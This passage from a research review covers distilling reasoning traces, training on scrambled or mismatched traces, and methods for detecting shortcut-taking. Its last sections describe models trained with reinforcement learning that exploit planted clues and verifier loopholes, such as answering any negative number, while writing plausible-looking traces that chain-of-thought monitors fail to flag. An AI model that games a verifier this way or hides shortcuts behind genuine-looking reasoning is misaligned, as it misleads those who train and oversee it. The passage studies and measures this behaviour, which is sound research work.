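Over the three stages, the student abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, and it corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. After the last stage, a new attempt preserved more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than telling the student it was wrong. The student seems to have treated the comment as an instruction to change its answer, without checking the chemistry.

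It is much less clear that distillation caused the student to abandon correct answers when challenged. Ordinary chat models also tend to give in when users challenge them. The original Qwen3-8B got almost nothing right, so it had few correct answers to abandon. The experimenters did not run the feedback test on the larger student. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points after the teacher stage but by 9.2 points after DPO, when the student was learning from its own outputs, so the later training may have made the problem worse.

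The larger student's results are also the study's strongest evidence against mere copying. Aneesh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on the same traces, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 79.0%. Its teacher, Kimi K3, scored 57.4% when it could not see the product. A student that only copied its teacher's way of writing would be unlikely to beat it by 21.6 points.

But much of that lead comes from how the dataset records reactions. It usually leaves out the reagent that drives a reduction, an oxidation or a deprotection (the removal of a temporary protecting group). Without the reagent, Kimi K3 tended to answer that no reaction takes place, while the student had learned from the recorded products that one does. If we exclude these three classes, the student scores about 82% and the teacher about 73%. The remaining lead of 9 points may come from the traces, from practice on 40,000 recorded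 products or from both. Training a student on the products alone would help show how much each contributes.

The two students learned from identical traces, yet the smaller one scored 31.0% and the larger one 79.0%. The starting model therefore limited how much the smaller student could learn from its teacher, much as Gudibande and colleagues had argued about imitations of ChatGPT.

### Finishing the teacher's solution

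If students differ so much in what they can learn from the same trace, it would be useful to know beforehand which traces suit which student. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose a measure called prefix recovery. They show a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and ask it to write the rest. The student makes four attempts from each point. Let $v_{f,k}$ be 1 if attempt $k$ reaches the right answer after the student has seen the fraction $f$ of the solution, and 0 otherwise. Prefix recovery is the share of the 12 attempts that succeed:

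$$R = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(v_{0.25,k} + v_{0.5,k} + v_{0.75,k}\right).$$

If a student succeeds in none of its four attempts from the 25% point, two of four from the halfway point and all four from the 75% point, its prefix recovery for that solution is 6/12, or 0.5.

The experimenters tested three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 1,000 solutions. They had chosen 500 that seemed hard for the smallest model to use, which they call "fragile", and 500 that seemed easy, which they call "robust".

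| Student | Fragile solutions | Robust solutions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 48.0% | 94.0% | 71.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 72.5% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| 4 billion | 84.8% | 99.1% | 91.9% |

For the smallest student, the gap between robust and fragile solutions fell from 65.7 points when it saw a quarter of the text to 23.4 points when it saw three quarters. The student therefore had most of its difficulty with the earlier steps, and could often finish once it was given them.

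Prefix recovery measures how well a student can use a particular trace, which is different from understanding the problem. A student that can solve the problem in its own way may fail when it has to continue from the middle of an unfamiliar method. A student may also succeed because the first 75% of the text leaves only a simple sum to do. The formula has no term for $f = 0$, where the student sees none of the solution, so we can't tell how much of the larger models' success came from the trace and how much they would have had without it. Subtracting each student's success rate without a prefix would give a better estimate of how much the trace helps.

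The overall percentages also depend on the equal mix of fragile and robust solutions, so 71.0% is not the smallest model's success rate on typical traces. All three models were tested before any distillation, so the rise from 71.0% to 91.9% is a difference between model sizes and does not measure what a student gains from a teacher.

Li and colleagues intend the measure mainly as a guide to training. They distilled students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the tokens it generated. This raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 21.2% to 25.5%, but made no difference to the 4-billion-parameter model. These results fit their claim that small students, which cannot use many of the traces as written, benefit most from the extra information. In a separate comparison, this method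 beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.8 points when students trained on fragile solutions and by 8.8 points when they trained on stable ones. This comparison supports the claim more directly because it changes the training method while keeping the group of solutions the same.

### Tracing sentences back to the teacher

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) study how a distilled student responds to problems outside its training set. They use a method called provenance tracing to test whether each sentence the student writes is more typical of its teacher or of the student before training.

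The experimenters feed the finished text back into the teacher, the original student and the distilled student, and record the probability each model gives to every token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they use the geometric mean

$$p = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right),$$

so that longer sentences do not automatically get lower scores. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give a score of 0.6. Let $p^T$, $p^S$ and $p^D$ be the scores from the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then sort the sentences into four types, with the conditions checked in this order:

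| Type | Condition | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | all three scores are within $\alpha$ of each other | distillation changed little |
| Teacher | $p^T - p^S > \beta$ | the sentence comes mainly from the teacher |
| Student | $p^S - p^T > \beta$ | the sentence comes mainly from the original student |
| Boosted | $p^T$ and $p^S$ are close, but $p^D$ differs | both models could write it, and distillation usually made it likelier |

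When three published students were tested on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of their text on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. So the students did not simply return to their old way of writing when the problems were new.

This is good evidence that something carries over from teacher to student, but the method cannot distinguish a useful idea from a habit of wording. "Wait, let me check that" may well count as a teacher sentence, because R1 writes such sentences much more often than the original student does. Part of the early peak also appears only because the method counts the marker that opens a trace as a sentence, and the original student rarely produces that marker.

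Liu and colleagues examined two students of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that teacher sentences were more common in correct answers. They suggest that writing more like a stronger model helps the student. The correlation could also arise because easier problems produce both more correct answers and more text to which the teacher assigns high probability. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would control for difficulty. Boosted sentences were more common in these students' wrong answers, so distillation also seems to strengthen some habits that do not help.

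The experimenters then used the method to select training data. From the teacher's several solutions to each question, they kept the one with the most teacher sentences. Across four combinations of teacher and student, this raised average scores on four mathematics benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing a solution at random.

Length explains a good part of this gain, since longer solutions have room for more teacher sentences. In one of the four combinations, the experimenters also tried choosing the longest solution. This gave an average of 57.9, compared with 56.2 for choosing at random and 58.7 for choosing the solution with the most teacher sentences. Choosing by length therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement without tracing any sentences. Longer solutions may have taught this student more, perhaps because they contain more worked steps, so copying a teacher's length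 is not always a fault.

### Similar style with wrong content

Changing the content of the traces while keeping their style separates the effects of the two more directly. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) distinguishes factual knowledge, which includes correct intermediate calculations, from reasoning behaviours, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation. In experiments with students trained on incorrect traces, it finds that neither correct final answers nor a wide variety of problems was the main limit on learning. Its explanation is that distillation mainly teaches students to organise knowledge they already have. The results from 920 unfiltered traces are consistent with this, since about 135 of those traces ended in a wrong answer.

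These findings suggest that form matters more than one might expect, but they do not show that students learn only a teacher's tone. Breaking a problem into parts is a matter of form, but it can also help a student solve the problem. A student can also learn correct content from an incorrect trace, since a solution that goes wrong in its last line may have 20 sound steps before it.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes changing the form of a model's reasoning traces while keeping their content, to stop competitors from training on them. GPT-4o rewrites each trace so that every partial conclusion comes before the reasoning that supports it. A person can still follow the argument, and may even find it clearer. But a student trained on the rewritten traces has to predict each conclusion before writing the steps that support it, using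 the limited computation a model can do for each token.

If the paper is right that this order is much harder to learn from, then students learn something from the steps in an ordinary trace, because a student that copied only vocabulary and length would hardly be affected by the new order. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which disturbing the structure of the traces had a large effect on the students' performance. These experiments don't show how closely a trace's content has to match the problem, because a wrong or rearranged trace is usually still about the right problem. Swapping in traces from other problems is a stricter test of this.

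## Training on scrambled or mismatched reasoning

If a student learns from the meaning of a trace, it should gain nothing from a trace that belongs to a different problem. Researchers at Arizona State University and their collaborators tested this on arithmetic stories and mazes, two tasks in which a program can check every step of a trace. They trained small models from scratch, so the models had no prior knowledge to use. Mismatched traces were slightly worse than no traces in the arithmetic stories, but in the mazes they worked about as well as correct traces, and sometimes much better.

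### An arithmetic story and its checks

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a program that generates school-style arithmetic problems. Ye and colleagues had created it to study how language models learn to reason. One problem, slightly reworded, contains these facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
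- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A valid trace works out one quantity at a time:

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
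| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 39, which leaves 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z = A × m = 336, which leaves 14 |

The walruses play no part. This problem takes five operations, one for each quantity, though a quantity that combines more numbers counts for more. A program then applies four checks to the trace:

1. The trace defines every name before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes for it.
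3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The trace ends with the quantity in the question.

If the model computed the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w, the trace would be invalid, even though A and Q both equal 21. The program does not check how a step combines its quantities, so a valid trace can still lead to a wrong answer.

### Clean, shuffled and swapped traces

The experimenters trained models with 124 million parameters, built like the early language model GPT-2, on problems with up to 15 operations and tested the models on new problems with up to 23 operations. The training examples always had the right answer, and only the traces differed. Swapped traces came from unrelated problems, while shuffled traces began with a jumble of their own tokens and then continued normally.

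| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

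A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, because one zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. On the longest problems, the swapped model did little better than that.

The swapped model scored 81.7% on familiar lengths, below the 87.6% of the model that wrote no trace. Its average is that high because about 57% of the test problems take five operations or fewer, and it answered almost all of these correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57% at nine operations and 20% at fifteen. If every length counted equally, its average would be about 63%.

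A small network can evidently do a few operations without writing them down. In one problem, the number of a shark's bones equaled a number given for a bass, which was 11. The swapped model wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, in which every quantity was zero, and then correctly answered 11. It had learned to write a trace without using it to reach the answer, much as R1's students copied the length and wording of their teacher's outputs.

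### Shuffled text that still contains the numbers

The model trained with 10% of the sentences shuffled did as well as the clean model, although none of its traces passed the checks. Its 2.1-point lead on the longest problems is not meaningful, because a second clean model scored only 47.3% on them. The experimenters always shuffled whole sentences, so the shuffling affected 21% of the tokens, more than the 10% in the label.

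These results don't show that the meaning of the trace was irrelevant, because most of the trace was intact and the jumble still contained the names and numbers from the missing steps. In one output from the 30% model, the readable steps used two correct values, B = 13 and K = 22, that the model had written in the jumble. In another, the model took a 5 from the jumble where it needed a 19, and the mistake carried through to the answer. So the jumble seems to have stored results that the later steps relied on, even though neither a person nor the checking program could follow it.

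Heavier shuffling removed most of the benefit. With 75% or more of the sentences shuffled, the models often didn't finish their output on longer problems, so their near-zero scores don't measure how well they could calculate.

### Right answers with invalid traces

The clean model was trained only on valid traces but sometimes wrote invalid ones. Of its correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. Just over half of those 750 traces had sound grammar and arithmetic, and the program found the fault only by comparing them with the problem.

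Most of these faults did no harm because of the way iGSM works. In 377 of the 750 traces, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value, which is common with only 23 possible values. In another 119, the model later multiplied the mistake by zero. These are mostly lucky mistakes in otherwise sensible traces, and they give little reason to think the model had a separate, hidden way of solving the problem.

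The checks also help predict whether an answer is right on the longest problems. Answers with valid traces were right 94% of the time, compared with 32% for those with invalid traces.

The 31.6% figure also depends on how well the model has learned the task. Ye and colleagues reported a model that gave both a right answer and a valid trace on 76.8% of the 23-operation problems, whereas the clean model did so on 39.7%. Even if the earlier model had answered every remaining problem correctly, only 23.2% of its right answers would have had invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe but could not reproduce the earlier model's accuracy. When they doubled the training, the share of correct answers with invalid traces fell only slightly, to about 29%.

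### Asking a different question about the same story

The clean model rarely calculated anything unnecessary, which Ye and colleagues had taken as a sign of planning. But in every training problem, the answer was the last quantity in the chain, the one that no other quantity depends on. A model could therefore produce the same trace either by working out what the question required or by following the chain to its end.

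To separate the two, the experimenters kept the story and asked about a different quantity. If the manatee problem asked for the number of salivary glands, the model could stop after three steps. On stories built with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger stories with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Of the unnecessary quantities the model added, 89% to 97% came from the chain for the original question, though that chain contained only 18% to 28% of those it could have added.

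This is good evidence that the model had partly learned to follow the chain. But more than 90% of its correct traces still contained nothing unnecessary, so it usually did respond to the question. Puduppully and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the model's economy fails under this test.

The training traces also affected how often a model took unnecessary steps. When the experimenters trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the story, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. The extra steps did not obviously lower its score on the longest problems, which was 68.7%.

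### Mazes with the wrong search

In an earlier paper, *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) swapped traces in a maze task. The model receives the walls, start and goal of a 30 × 30 grid and must write a legal path, not necessarily the shortest.

The traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of open cells that it could explore next. It repeatedly closes the open cell $n$ with the lowest value of

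$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It then adds the free neighbours of that cell to the list. A cell that is 5 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has a value of 10. The trace records each cell as A* opens or closes it, so a program can replay the search. A trace is invalid if it closes a cell that is not open, for example, or enters a wall.

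The experimenters trained models with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from mazes of corridors without loops, and others from grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows how often each model found a legal path in four kinds of maze.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Corridors | Corridors with fewer branches | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
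| Corridors | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they matched or beat the models trained on correct traces in almost every test. The result for random walls held when the experimenters retrained the models from different starting weights, with 86.8% for swapped traces and 64.9% for correct ones.

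They also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. They found lower accuracy with the mixtures than with either pure set, and suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. A mixture does pose an extra difficulty, because the model cannot predict whether the trace it is writing will be useful.

### Reinforcement learning without better traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained these models further with GRPO. The corridor model with correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6% accuracy on corridor mazes, and the share of its correct paths with a valid trace went from 97% to 98%. The random-wall model improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on random walls, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

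That fall is too large to come only from newly solved mazes. The share of all mazes with both a legal path and a valid trace dropped from about 46% to 39%, so the model must have stopped writing valid traces for some mazes. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards the path whether or not the trace is valid. The swapped corridor model improved from 83.3% to 99.5% without ever writing a valid trace.

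### Why swapping has different effects

The two tasks become harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes have a different pattern of walls but the same grid size. The unfamiliar stories have longer chains of calculations, where each step depends on earlier results. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that once a chain is too long for the network to work through internally, the model has to write down intermediate results. A trace from a different problem, such as one about canned peas, does not contain those results.

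The form of the answer probably matters too. The answer to a story is a single number, so the model must do all the work before writing it. A path has many cells, and the model can see the ones it has already written when it chooses the next, so it can do some of the work while writing the answer.

This doesn't explain why swapped traces were so much better than no traces in the mazes. The swapped traces may have taught the model about coordinates and neighbouring cells, since even a search of the wrong maze contains thousands of tokens about how cells connect. Alternatively, writing more tokens may have given the network more computation before it had to answer. Pfau and colleagues found that meaningless filler can help with a task that divides into parallel parts, but it did not replace step-by-step working. The maze experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

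A model trained on correct traces can also be misled by its own mistakes in a long search, because it relies on the trace. Swapped traces avoid this problem by teaching the model to ignore the trace. Consistent with this explanation, 31% of the random-wall model's traces across the test mazes contained text that the program could not parse, compared with 4% for its swapped counterpart.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% on similar mazes to 16.2% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 88% to 52%. This resembles the decline in the arithmetic stories, but they did not run this test on a swapped model. If a swapped model performed well on mazes that need longer searches, the explanation based on long chains would look much weaker.

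### What a valid or invalid trace can establish

A model can do useful computation even when its trace is invalid. The shuffled models stored correct values in unreadable text, and the swapped models must have computed their short answers outside the visible steps.

A valid trace also does not prove that the model used it. The model without traces solved nearly every story with up to five operations, so a perfect trace for such a problem could be unnecessary. In the mazes, about 8% of the corridor model's responses contained a search that followed the rules of A* but ended in a different path from the model's answer.

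On long stories with 15 operations, training on clean traces raised accuracy from 24.7% to 98.8%. But this compares models with different training, so it doesn't show that a particular answer depended on a particular step. Showing that would require changing the step in a trained model.

The Arizona State group draws a stronger lesson in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), which urges researchers to stop treating reasoning traces as records of thought. It proposes that a trace may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it. The results with shuffled traces fit this idea well. But the group's maze paper also concludes that enforcing the meaning of traces is unnecessary if the goal is performance. The arithmetic stories count against that as a general rule, because swapping their traces removed almost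 all of the model's ability on long problems.

### From small models to pretrained ones

A model trained from scratch can learn only from its training examples, so the cause of a result is easier to find. A large pretrained model may already be able to solve the problem, and the traces may only prompt it to use that ability. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this possibility by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 50,000 corridor mazes, with the A* traces written in English.

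| Fine-tuning data for Qwen3-8B | Corridors | Corridors with fewer branches | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Paths with correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Paths with swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, since training on swapped traces improved greatly on the original Qwen model. But training on paths alone improved on it at least as much in all three columns, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces helped considerably in the corridors with fewer branches. These results are closer to those from the arithmetic stories than to those from the small maze models.

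Other experiments suggest that pretrained models tolerate a lot of wrong content. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models did better at question answering when fine-tuned on incorrect traces with right answers than on correct traces. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the structure of long traces was critical, while training on incorrect samples made little difference. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters improved even when every training trace ended in a wrong answer. However, it notes that such traces are often only partly flawed, which is much less drastic than swapping in a trace about another problem.

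Reinforcement learning can also repair damage from bad traces. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a pretrained model, on solutions to school arithmetic problems with planted mistakes. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy was 43.6% after training on clean solutions, but averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. After reinforcement learning (GRPO) with correct answer keys, models trained on either kind of solution scored about 60%.

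Many of the corrupt examples also had wrong final answers, so the fall to 13.8% can't be attributed to bad reasoning alone. Accuracy fell most when only the final answer was wrong, and least when only the reasoning trace was wrong.

Misra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples of addition with wrong sums. After GRPO, this model scored 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for GRPO without any fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning supplies the form and reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. Part of the gain may come from better formatting, since their scoring program accepted only answers in an exact format. They scored only the answers, so we don't know whether the traces became valid.

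The experiments from scratch show that a model can give a correct answer with an invalid trace, even when every training trace is valid and the model has no incentive to hide its reasoning. They do not measure how often this happens in large models, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly. A better test would compare copies of a pretrained model fine-tuned on correct traces, on swapped traces and on answers alone, using checkable problems that the model cannot solve without writing down intermediate results. The corridor mazes are too easy for this test, since Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of them after training on paths alone.

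## Planted clues: removing them and cutting the reasoning short

When researchers plant a clue in a prompt or a loophole in a verifier, they know what the shortcut is and can check each answer for it. They remove the clue, or score the answer with a verifier that has no loophole, and see whether the model still passes. Outside such experiments, the shortcut may be unknown, so some newer methods cut the reasoning trace short and test how early the model could have given a passing answer.

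### Removing the clue or the loophole

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* counts an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the clue or loophole in place and fails without it. For a loophole, the experimenters rescore the same answer, as in the renaming test for the train rules, so chance doesn't affect the result. For a clue, the model must answer a new prompt and may fail by chance. Suppose a model ignores the clue and solves a problem in 70% of attempts. If it gets only one attempt without the clue, the test would wrongly count 30% of its passing answers as shortcuts. Sampling several answers with and without the clue would reduce this error.

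Removing the clue can also miss shortcuts, because a model that can solve the problem may still copy the clue when it is present. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, therefore replace the right clue with a wrong one, so that a model that copies it fails even if it can solve the problem.

Answers to questions without a clue can also show whether a model trained on clues has lost its reasoning ability or just stopped using it. In one example from *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, a model trained on prompts that contained the answer was given a problem without it. Of 93 students, 70 take mathematics, 54 take a language, and everyone takes at least one. How many take only mathematics? The model could still solve this problem. It correctly worked out 39, but then wrote that problems of this type usually have a different answer and gave 28.

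### Text cues in image ratings

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted cues in a task where the model should use only the image. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, to rate image quality, and rewarded it when its rating was close enough to the average human rating. Each prompt also included one of two versions of a text cue, such as a statement that the image came from a good source or a bad one.

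For each kind of cue, they trained two models on the same images. In correlated training, about 90% of the prompts paired one version of the cue with high-quality images and the other with low-quality ones. In the control, they shuffled the cues. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's, which compares only how the ratings order the images.

| Cue | Training | Cue matches quality | Cue reversed | No cue |
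|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | correlated | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| | shuffled | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.818 |
| Good or bad source | correlated | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 |
| | shuffled | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| Preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | correlated | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 |
| | shuffled | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Neutral sentence, eight times or once | correlated | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |
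| | shuffled | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.823 |

The trained models used a cue only if it had predicted the human rating during training. Changing "bad source" to "good source" raised the correlated model's rating of the same image by 1.36 points on average, but changed the control's rating by less than 0.01.

The original model already relied on the cues that stated the quality outright. The preliminary rating shifted the model's own rating by 0.82 points, and training with shuffled cues removed this reliance. The original model hardly responded to the letters or the repeated sentence, so reinforcement learning created the dependence on those cues.

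When the cue was the letters or the repeated sentence, the correlated models did as well as the controls on examples without it. They had learned both to judge the images and to use the cue. A test that only measured accuracy without the cue would have missed their use of it, but reversing the cue revealed it. Using a cue that is right 90% of the time is a sensible way to predict a rating, but it is a shortcut here because the intended task is to judge the image.

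### Shortcuts in theory-of-mind stories

Existing training data can contain clues that nobody planted. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for them in eight datasets on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. They had a language model suggest simple rules, turned each into a short program and ran it on questions the model had not seen. A rule counted as a shortcut if it was at least 20 percentage points more accurate than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also looked for superficial features, such as an option's length, that gave away the right answer.

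Four of the datasets had shortcuts. In ExploreToM, two rules are enough to get 87% of the questions right without considering anyone's beliefs. The first rule is to answer questions about rooms with the only room in the story, or the most prominent one. The second is to answer questions about containers with the last container mentioned.

Some of the other rules are less damning. In a dataset called ToMi, naming the last container is the correct way to answer questions about where an object "really" is, so this rule is always right. These questions don't test theory of mind, but a model that follows the rule isn't taking a shortcut.

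Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM with GRPO. Its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on new ExploreToM questions but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on another dataset, Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM has an even stronger shortcut, a different rule that gets 95% of the answers right. The fall is therefore good evidence that the model learned habits specific to ExploreToM, but weaker evidence that it got worse at theory of mind.

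A language-model judge's rating of the traces' logical consistency also fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10 after training on ExploreToM. It rose from 4.2 to 8.3 after training on OpenToM, a dataset in which the experimenters had found no shortcuts, which suggests that the ExploreToM data caused the decline. However, the judge's rating for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8 after training on ExploreToM. Zhong and colleagues dismiss this rise because a model that reaches its answer in a few tokens does not need to invent facts. The same brevity may have lowered the consistency rating, since a very short trace contains little argument to judge.

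Besides removing clues, they rewrote the fact that should decide the answer, for example by changing "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed. On OpenToM, the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, while that of a model fine-tuned on the answers alone fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. The first model was more responsive to the facts that matter. But only the first model wrote a trace before answering, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning and writing a trace.

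### Cutting the trace at several points

These tests require someone to know or guess the clue. Wang and colleagues propose Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE), a method based on the assumption that a shortcut takes less work than the real solution. A model that uses a shortcut should therefore be able to give a passing answer early, even if it then writes a long and plausible trace. Lanham and colleagues had already used forced early answers in 2023 to measure how much a model depends on its traces in general. TRACE instead scores individual responses and measures the reward they earn.

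The tester takes a finished trace, keeps the first part of it and adds the markers that end the trace and open the answer, which forces the model to answer at once. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues sample five answers at each cut and average the training reward. In programming, they take one answer and use the share of tests it passes, or full reward if it exploits the loophole. They then plot the reward against the fraction of the trace kept and take the area under the curve (AUC). If $R_i$ is the average reward at fraction $f_i$, and straight lines join the points, the area is

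$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (f_i - f_{i-1})\,\frac{R_{i-1} + R_i}{2}.$$

In an invented example, two models both pass 90% of the time with their full traces:

| Share of the trace kept (invented) | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut user | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Solver | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.39 |

The solver's area is 0.25 × (0.075 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8), or 0.39. Unlike the final reward, the area distinguishes these models.

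Wang and colleagues decide which areas are suspicious by comparing them with the average score of the same model before reinforcement learning. They assume that the earlier model does not yet exploit the loophole and mostly passes the easiest problems. If the trained model scores higher on harder problems, it is probably doing less work than the problems require.

### TRACE against monitors that read the trace

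Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics and programming problems with two kinds of loophole. In some runs, the prompt gave away the answer. For example, the mathematics prompts began with the right answer disguised as a problem number. In the others, the verifier also accepted a class of wrong answers, such as any negative number. Training continued until each model earned more reward than one trained without a loophole. TRACE scores rose when the models began to exploit the loophole, while trace length changed similarly with and without it.

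For comparison, the experimenters had larger models read the responses and judge whether they were genuine. These monitors had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming. The experimenters scored both methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are shortcuts) and recall (the share of shortcuts that are flagged). TRACE's F1 was more than 65% higher than the monitor's in mathematics and more than 30% higher in programming.

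In that comparison, the shortcuts came from one model and the genuine answers from another, so a method could do well partly by telling the models apart. A fairer version used a single 3-billion-parameter model's answers to problems with and without the clue. In mathematics, TRACE came close to a perfect F1 of 1, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also did better than the monitor when only a quarter or half of the mathematics training data had a loophole, with an F1 above 0.8.

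A monitor can miss the negative-number shortcut because the trace can look like an ordinary attempt until the final answer. In one example, the model worked through a problem about arranging books, reached 115,200 and answered −115,200. When the experimenters cut such traces short, the model gave negative numbers from the start, and the verifier accepted them all. A high TRACE score therefore does not mean that the model already knew its final answer, since any negative number would have passed.

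Wang and colleagues also claim that TRACE can reveal unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model identified the disguised problem number, but they had already told it in the prompt that the suspicious cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question. Grouping by score may well be useful, but this experiment does not show that it can reveal a loophole that nobody suspects.

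### Early commitment without a verifier

TRACE needs the training verifier to score every early answer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) avoids this by comparing the forced early answers with the model's own final answer. This works when the model copies a clue, but it might miss the negative numbers, because the early numbers may differ from the final one.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* uses the model's probabilities instead of sampled answers. Its method, ConfLens, also forces an answer after each step of the trace, but records only the probabilities $p_i$ of every possible first token of that answer. Its confidence score is the entropy with its sign reversed,

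$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. If the model gives 90% to one token and 10% to another, $C$ is −0.33. If it divides the probability equally among ten tokens, $C$ is −2.30. The area under the curve of $C$ is large when the model commits to an answer early.

The experimenters tested three settings. In the first, an untrained model read a prompt that attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor. In the second, the model had trained on prompts that began with the answer. In the third, it had trained with a biased verifier, which in mathematics also accepted any multiple of 5. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, with GPT-4o as the monitor.

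| Task and setting | Monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, answer in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, biased verifier | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, answer in the prompt | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
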